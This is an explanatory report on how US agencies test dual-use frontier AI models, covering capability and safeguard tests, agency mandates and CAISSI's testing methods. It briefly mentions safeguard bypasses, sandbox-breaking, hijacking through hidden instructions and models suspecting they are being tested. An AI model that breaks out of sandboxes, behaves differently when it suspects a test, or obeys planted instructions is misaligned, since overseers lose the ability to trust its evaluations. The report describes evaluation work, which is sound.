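# How governments evaluate frontier AI models that serve both civilian and security customers

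## What is being evaluated when civilian and security agencies use the same model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with software tools. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading ones, and governments buy them for office work, public services, defence and intelligence. A frontier model is called dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military or security purposes. Someone has to test a model before officials rely on it. In the United States, that work falls to a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the security agencies, and each agency that wants to use the model. The United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work differently.

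Suppose a benefits office and a military planning staff buy the same model. The benefits office wants it to summarise claimants' files and draft decision letters, and the planning staff wants it to read logistics reports and compare ways of moving a brigade. Both receive the same weights but use them in different systems. The benefits office connects the model to medical and income records, where an error can leave a claimant unable to pay rent. The planning staff runs it on a classified network, where an error can end up in a military order. A laboratory test showing that the model gives little help with making a nerve agent is reassuring to both buyers, but it isn't enough for either to decide whether the model suits its work.

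Several US government names changed in 2025 and 2026. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Official texts now call the Department of Defense the Department of War. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the phrase currently has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", so it does not indicate how capable a system is.

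### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In trade law, "dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses. People who test AI models often use the term differently. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains it as technology that people could use for good or bad, such as a process for synthesising a protein, which can yield a good material or a bad one. The first meaning concerns who the customer is and the second concerns the application, and a customer's being civilian or military does not determine whether the application is harmful. A university chemist and a poisoner are both civilians, and a soldier might ask a model to reword a leave request.

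The customer determines which rules apply and which official signs. Benchmarks can't identify the customer, but they can at least probe for harmful applications. Scale AI, working with CAISSI, attempted this with DualChem, the benchmark in FedScoop's report. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on its 600 realistic chemistry questions, whose purpose is ambiguous. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Even when a model identified a question as dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers expected more refusals where risk was high and benefit low, but found no such pattern.

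Scale builds tests commercially and keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them, which leaves outsiders little means of checking the figures. The result is still plausible, because a student and a poisoner can type the same question and the model receives no other information about them.

### Weights, safeguards and system

A model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Evaluators can't identify capabilities by reading the weights, so they test how well the model performs hard tasks, preferably without refusals. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to the official May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (EIN Presswire). Refusals hide an ability without removing it, so it is still there if a thief copies the weights or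 a user gets past the filters.

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. They are partly in the model's weights, because training puts the refusals there, but filters are separate programs that read inputs and outputs. Someone who tests safeguards tries to get past them, and should also count how often they block legitimate work. The results can quickly become outdated, since a developer can change a filter without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on an existing model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, so a safeguard test from July would no longer have described the product, although Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

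An agency runs a complete system, which is the model together with its instructions, data, tools and users. Even tests of a model's raw ability use some system of this kind. Anthropic's assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, included exercises in which participants used the model on demanding scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to the product's interfaces and tools and not necessarily to the model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The same model would presumably have done better with better interfaces and tools, so the results are a fair estimate of what that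 set-up can do but only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

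Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Fable 5.2 customers therefore sometimes get answers from another model, so a thorough test of the product would have to cover all three.

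The two versions should perform alike on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For cybersecurity, the company lists only the Mythos scores, including 89.6% on a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. An agency that bought Fable would overestimate its performance by relying on this figure. It would also underestimate what a thief could do with the stolen model if it mistook Fable's refusals for a lack of ability. The gap in cybersecurity can be very wide. In June 2026, Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reported that active safeguards almost entirely prevented the previous generation of Fable from succeeding at offensive cyber tasks.

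Shortly after that generation's June launch, researchers found a way around its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. Once users can get past the safeguards, the public version carries much the same risk as the restricted one.

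Mythos has civilian users too, so Fable and Mythos are not simply the civilian and military versions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses Mythos to find bugs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos without joining the cybersecurity verification programme if they use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. In that case, the product provides some of the restrictions on how the model is used. On capability alone, the benefits office and the planning staff could probably both manage with Fable, while a cyber-defence team in either department would have reason to apply for Mythos.

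### Four kinds of review

When someone reports that a government has "evaluated" a model, they may mean any of four things.

| Review | Question it answers | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test of dangerous capability | How much could the model help someone do serious harm if nothing restrained it? | Will the version on sale give that help? |
| Test of safeguards | How hard is it to get restricted help out of the product? | How much damage would follow if someone succeeded? |
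| Information-security authorization | Is the security risk of running this information system acceptable? | Are the model's answers correct? |
| Assessment of fitness for a particular use | Does the system do this job well enough for its users and the people it affects? | What could a hostile user do with the same model elsewhere? |

Tests of dangerous capability mainly evaluate the model's weights. Many measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. In Anthropic's exercises, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The official US method is still a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is open for comment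 until 22 February. What a model can do without restraints does not depend on which agency is buying it, so this kind of test suits a shared review, in which several agencies use the results of one evaluation.

A safeguard test is of little use without a capability test, because weak filters do almost no harm on a model that has nothing dangerous to reveal. Strict filters, meanwhile, can make a model less useful to the agency that buys it. If a public-health laboratory chose Fable 5.2, most of its biology questions would go to an older model, even though Anthropic counted about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing than with the previous version.

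Information-security authorization is much older than frontier AI. A named official examines the evidence about an information system and formally accepts the risk of running it by granting an authorization to operate. US law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines information security as protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information. "Integrity" here means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information, not that the information is true. The benefits office's system could therefore tell a claimant the wrong amount even if the office encrypted every file, logged every query and held a valid authorization.

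A fitness assessment is meant to catch errors such as the wrong amount in a benefits letter. American officials often classify this work as TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one group in NIST's AI consortium is preparing tools to help determine whether AI systems meet their design requirements and suffice for their intended uses. Intended uses differ between offices, so much of this work has to be agency-specific review, which an agency does for its own data, systems, users and purposes. For example, the benefits office needs to know whether letters are right for claimants with unusual histories, and the planning staff needs to know whether tired officers notice a bad assumption.

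Anthropic's assessment describes subtle but pervasive failures of judgement in Mythos 5.2, such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A hurried reader could easily miss such errors. Both 5.2 versions also say more often than other recent Claude models that they suspect they are being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A trial in the agency's own workflow probably reduces this problem because it looks more like real work, but it cannot remove it.

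### Where the law draws the line

US law divides federal information systems into national security systems and all the rest. A system belongs to the first group, in the definition that NIST reproduces, if it meets any one of five tests:

- it supports intelligence work,
- it helps to make or break codes for national security,
- commanders use it to direct military forces,
- it includes equipment built into a weapon as an essential part, or
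- military or intelligence missions depend on it critically and directly.

A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. It makes no difference whether the agency or a contractor runs it. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, do not count as mission-critical. That exclusion applies only to the mission-critical criterion, so a payroll system that holds classified names could still qualify under the classification criterion.

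The definition applies to information systems, not to models, vendors or whole departments, so it does not place a model by itself in either category. The planning staff's system would almost certainly be a national security system, because it supports command of forces and holds classified plans. The benefits office's system would not be one, and ordinarily neither would a military personnel office's system that uses the same model to draft leave letters. The Department of War therefore has systems of both kinds, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reflects this by listing national security systems, Department of War information systems and civilian federal systems separately.

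Different officials oversee civilian and national security systems. A statute published by GovInfo requires agency heads to apply a separate set of standards to national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, deals with those systems across the government. It dates from a 1990 presidential directive, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The same directive provides for a National Manager, a role held by the Director of the National Security Agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security oversees civilian agencies' networks through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and an earlier executive order on cybersecurity in GovInfo's collection expressly separates the two authorities.

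These information security rules determine who must protect the planning staff's copy of the model and who must protect the benefits office's copy. They do not require anyone to measure the model's dangerous capabilities twice. Whether one agency may rely on another's results is a separate policy question.

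## Which US bodies evaluate these models, and who gave each its part?

Two presidential memoranda, an executive order and a Commerce Department press statement have divided the testing of dangerous capabilities among US agencies. Presidents and cabinet secretaries can replace such documents without congressional approval, and they have done so repeatedly since October 2024. The original plan gave the central role to a civilian centre, CAISSI. By December 2026, the security agencies were responsible for more of the work and CAISSI's position was unsettled.

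### The 2024 division of labour

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, divided testing among agencies by subject and level of secrecy (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It gave unclassified testing to CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute was to be the government's main contact with AI developers and to lead voluntary testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, the tests would also cover risks to privacy and civil rights. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

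The National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for classified cyber testing. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a quick way to test how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same 120 days to work towards testing models for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department was to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. The evaluators were to test models largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training) that might improve performance. Testing after fine-tuning gives a better idea of what a well-resourced thief could get from stolen weights.

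No single agency was in charge of classified chemical and biological testing. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and CAISSI had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for it. Homeland Security would supply threat information, and Energy would set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests. The roadmap also had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the evaluations for weapons development, since other countries may see a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen as an attempt to design one.

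Under the scheme, any agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with CAISSI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, CAISSI would be the main channel for telling the developer. A company would therefore deal mostly with one office even if several agencies tested its model. CAISSI had no part in deciding whether a system suited the government's own national security work, so the military planning staff's department would have had to judge that for itself.

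All of these deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, so a new administration inherited most of the building work.

### A press statement as mandate

On 23 January 2025, the new administration issued an executive order telling officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Memorandum 25 nonetheless stayed formally in place until June 2026. In the meantime, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre and gave it a new brief.

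The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, kept the centre's two main functions, which were to serve as industry's primary contact in government for testing and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list no longer included autonomy or civil rights, although its wording, "such as", left room for autonomy tests. The new duties mostly concerned other countries. The centre was to assess adversaries' models, look for backdoors and covert influence in them, and guard against foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

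This brief is still current. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats it almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". But a department's statement about its own unit does not oblige a developer to hand over a model or any other agency to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies this as the centre's basic problem, saying that it has some of the best technical staff in Washington but that nobody in government or at the companies is legally bound to listen to them.

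CAISI found partners under this mandate. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out different models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two bodies planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies to adopt, as well as hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The benefits office could use such material. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

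### What changed in June 2026

Two directives in one week then changed how the work was divided. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials that the Treasury Secretary and the directors of NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the process, and that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Memorandum 25 had already assigned classified cyber testing to NSA. The order added a threshold that carries consequences and brought in the Treasury, which had no testing role in the 2024 plan.

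The other directive followed a few days later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25. It is addressed to 15 officials, and the Commerce Secretary, one of the addressees in 2024, is not among them. CAISSI does not appear anywhere in the text. The main tasks that bear on evaluation are these:

- The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.
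- The Director of National Intelligence gives priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States.
- The Secretary of Energy develops ways of applying AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the department's AI research programme.
- The Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and copying. These may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.
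- The same four officials start exchanges through which security agencies can share data and models.

The testing methods, partnerships and exchanges had a deadline of 120 days, which ran out in early October.

CAISI's absence from NSPM-11 is probably partly a demotion. But most of NSPM-11 concerns how security agencies buy, protect and use AI, and Biden's Memorandum 25 had also kept the centre out of most of that. The mandate Lutnick gave the centre survived too, because it never depended on Biden's memorandum.

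The provisions that lapsed with the old text seem more important. These were the nuclear, chemical and biological assignments, the duty to send results to CAISI within 30 days, and the centre's role as the channel for warning developers. NSPM-11's only instruction on dealings with companies is that agencies coordinate "when practicable". The memorandum also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which may well assign some of this work again, and it does not change any authority agencies have by statute. Public documents do not show whether the Department of Energy now tests models for nuclear risk under a secret instruction, on its own authority or not at all.

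The roles of CAISI and the Director of National Intelligence now also overlap. Under the 2025 statement, CAISI leads evaluations of adversaries' AI systems, and under NSPM-11, the Director analyses foreign AI. Neither text settles whose judgement prevails if the two disagree about, for example, a Chinese model's cyber capabilities.

### The halt in publication

The disagreement over CAISSI's role became public within days of the two directives. A Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The centre continued testing internally. The same sources said the White House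 also had CAISSI remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for security to count for more in model evaluation, and the order was a victory for them. In its public reply, the White House did not address the halt. A spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda. A better argument for secrecy than any in her reply is that attackers can learn from a detailed public assessment which model is good at finding software flaws, and so worth stealing, and which defences to expect. That argument is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download.

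Some of Cairncross's colleagues objected that the executive order gave a new group the work CAISSI was already doing, and they resented the influence he had gained over the process. The objection is partly fair, because CAISSI had been testing models' cyber capabilities before release. But CAISSI leads only unclassified work, and NSA had been responsible for classified cyber tests since 2024.

OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. Analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. A company like OpenAI therefore had reason to prefer a civilian evaluator that it already knew and that worked by voluntary agreement. David Sacks, a venture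 capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing could slow deployment whichever body carried it out.

In his letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd accepted the security case and praised NSA's expertise. He asked the White House to let NSA and CAISI work together and to make CAISI's research public "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. His office made the request public on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

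Publication resumed on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the Journal's story, with NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a Chinese model whose weights are public. CAISI had finished the work on 8 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier, and that the Chinese model's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on another Chinese model, which CAISI evaluated jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute.

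Both reports concerned Chinese models, so their release did not show that CAISI could again publish on American ones. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that even the assessments of Chinese models had become less thorough. He cited press reports that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and publish as appropriate. He also asked Lutnick to justify the June halt.

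Publication delays did not start with Cairncross. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 results came out in days. The delays therefore seem to depend more on what senior officials want than on how long the tests take.

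By November the reports had stopped again. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is probably true of assessments of named models, but not of its other research. In early December, two recent CAISSI documents were at the top of NIST's news list: the draft on measuring uplift and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. FedScoop reported that Scale also unveiled DualChem in October. CAISSI still tells the public how to test models, but since July it seems to have released very little about what its own tests found.

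### Who runs the Commerce centre, and who does what

CAISI has had little stable leadership to defend its position. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led it for four days in April 2026 before the White House forced a resignation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, has been acting head since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press, or closer to a sixth according to Transformer in July.

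CAISSI also had little influence over the biggest decisions of the summer. Transformer reports that it apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the June export controls, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but that the president's advisers and several business leaders effectively settled the matter among themselves. CAISSI had just as little influence when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August, senators who wanted a clear public framework in place of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" addressed their letter to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), which suggests that it had become hard to tell who was in charge.

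The White House has since moved closer to running the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would make the move less of a takeover than it sounds. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement fear that politics could bias or suppress the findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen.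 CAISSI formally remains part of NIST.

The table shows how US bodies divide evaluation work as of December 2026, as far as public texts establish it. It omits testing each agency does for its own purposes.

| Body | Domain | Classification level | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; foreign models | Unclassified | Commerce Department statement of June 2025; voluntary agreements with developers |
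| NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Cyber capabilities of the most advanced models | Classified | Executive Order 14409 |
| Secretary of War, through NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | Standard testing methods for national security AI | Varies with the subject | NSPM-11 |
| Department of Energy | Nuclear and radiological risk | Classified and unclassified under the 2024 plan | No public presidential assignment since June 2026 |
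| Energy and Homeland Security, with CAISSI | Chemical and biological risk, beyond CAISSI's unclassified tests | Classified under the 2024 plan | No public presidential assignment since June 2026 |
| General Services Administration, with CAISSI | Models for civilian agencies on USAi | Not specified | Agreement of March 2026 between the two bodies |

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

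In late September 2026 the administration added private evaluation through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of large AI companies and called morally binding. The companies promised to set up teams to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, work with independent outside auditors and create an independent board to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz (2026), they have until the end of the year to form the teams and hire the auditors, and they want the board, which will judge compliance with the Accord, to meet by 31 January 2027.

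The Accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' performance. It is also unclear how the Accord affects CAISSI's role. In La Nación's longer version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. One answer is that companies can limit an outside auditor's access or dismiss it, whereas they cannot dismiss CAISSI, although it also depends on voluntary access.

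On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. His post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, presented it as the next step after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the others named in the reported charter. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. No one named comes from the Commerce Department, though the White House has not released detailed information about the group.

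The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its remit reportedly covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biosecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

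The Force appears to have taken no public position on who should test the models. Clayton has said only that governance will develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar organisation in July, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies, which Clayton leads, have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

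Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, expects appointments like Clayton's and Michael's to make model safety a matter of executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place as vice chair is slight evidence against this, since consumer protection is part of the Federal Trade Commission's job. The Force's report may give a better indication of whether Toh is right. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' deadline for their board's first meeting. The Force would then have to recommend standards for advanced models with almost no experience of whether the Accord's private audits work.

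## How are dangerous capabilities tested before release?

CAISI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees, and it publishes little about the results. Its methods are easier to see in its reports on Chinese models, which it tested after release. It probably tests unreleased American models in much the same way, since it runs released American models through the same tests for comparison.

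### The voluntary agreements

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreement as voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

The agreements let CAISSI evaluate models before and after public release, do other research with the developers, and test in classified settings. According to NIST's announcement of the May agreements, CAISSI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This figure is for evaluations, so it could include many repeated tests of a few models. The announcement mentions no pass mark or power to delay a release. If CAISSI finds something alarming, the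 developer decides what to do unless another part of the government steps in.

Companies have several reasons to agree to government testing. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that Microsoft regularly tests its own models but that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise. Gold also reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the White House was then considering a formal review process because Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed governments, banks and utilities the month before. Developers may have hoped that voluntary tests would make compulsory ones less likely. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests, and that the partnerships could help with this.

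### Access, with and without safeguards

Suppose one of these developers plans to release a model in two months, and both the benefits office and the military planning staff intend to buy it. The developer first gives CAISSI access, most likely through a remote connection. CAISSI, then called CAISI, accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISSI ran it on its own cloud servers. With remote access, the developer keeps the weights, which lowers the risk of theft, but CAISSI has to trust that the version it tests is the one customers will get.

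Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none. If a fully protected model fails to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Without safeguards, failure is much better evidence of inability. Testers then turn the safeguards back on to measure how much of the model's capability an ordinary customer could reach.

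For the capability tests in July, CAISSI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked the filters used in the public products but still had the refusals learned in training. Someone who stole the weights could train those refusals away, so the scores may understate what they could do. For the safeguard tests, CAISSI used the public configurations of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

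ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, served as both a capability test and a safeguard test. It covers 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and a model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. In the capability test, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. For the safeguard test, CAISSI took ten of the same tasks and counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused, but it turned down most requests in another test where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to have depended more on how a request was worded than on what the work could lead to.

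CAISI treats such results for an open-weight model as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because the tests covered only what users can achieve with prompts. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's refusals.

### Choosing and running the tests

Commerce's 2025 statement named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns, and CAISSI builds much of its work around them. The July report covers cyber capability, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. CAISSI also measured general ability in software, science and mathematics, but these measurements are not a good substitute for testing each danger. For example, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a leading American model from December 2025, but it matched one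 from February 2026 in cyber tasks.

Most of the tests are automated. CAISSI gives the model a task and some tools, and a simple program carries out the model's commands and returns the results until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The limit was 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and a million tokens (fragments of text) for a set of hacking puzzles. Tokens the model read counted for less than tokens it wrote. An attacker with more money could let the model work for much longer.

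Small choices in the set-up also affect the score. CAISSI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in instructions, supporting software and budget. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer supplied. A developer and CAISSI could therefore report different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

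CAISI guards against flattering results in two main ways. It fixed its benchmarks before evaluating the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it keeps some tests private so that models can't learn the answers in training. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 matching leading American models on many benchmarks. CAISI found weaker performance on some tests that the company had not reported, including a private one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. On CAISI's combined measure, the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

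That combined measure uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISSI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty should therefore solve it about 91% of the time. The overall estimates in July drew on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the method gives each model a single ability score, it could hide a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at something dangerous. CAISSI reduces this problem by fitting a separate scale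 for cyber tasks.

### Experts from other agencies

No single office is likely to employ enough specialists in hacking, pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear weapons, so CAISI convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to the May announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A specialist can spot a wrong answer that would impress a layperson, or recognize that a correct one is already in standard textbooks. Developers also don't have to negotiate access with each agency separately. But participation is optional, and the announcement doesn't specify how much weight an outside expert's opinion carries.

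Nuclear weapons tests are the hardest to share with developers because the questions, as well as the answers, may be secret. If a weapons specialist typed a precise question into a company's ordinary service, the company's logs could contain classified information. The May agreements offer a way to avoid this by allowing the model to be moved to a classified setting. Specialists with security clearances could write the questions, run the model and mark its answers there, then give the developer only a general conclusion, such as that the model needs a stronger filter for nuclear topics. The developer would have to accept that conclusion without seeing the evidence, which would make it harder to fix the exact weakness.

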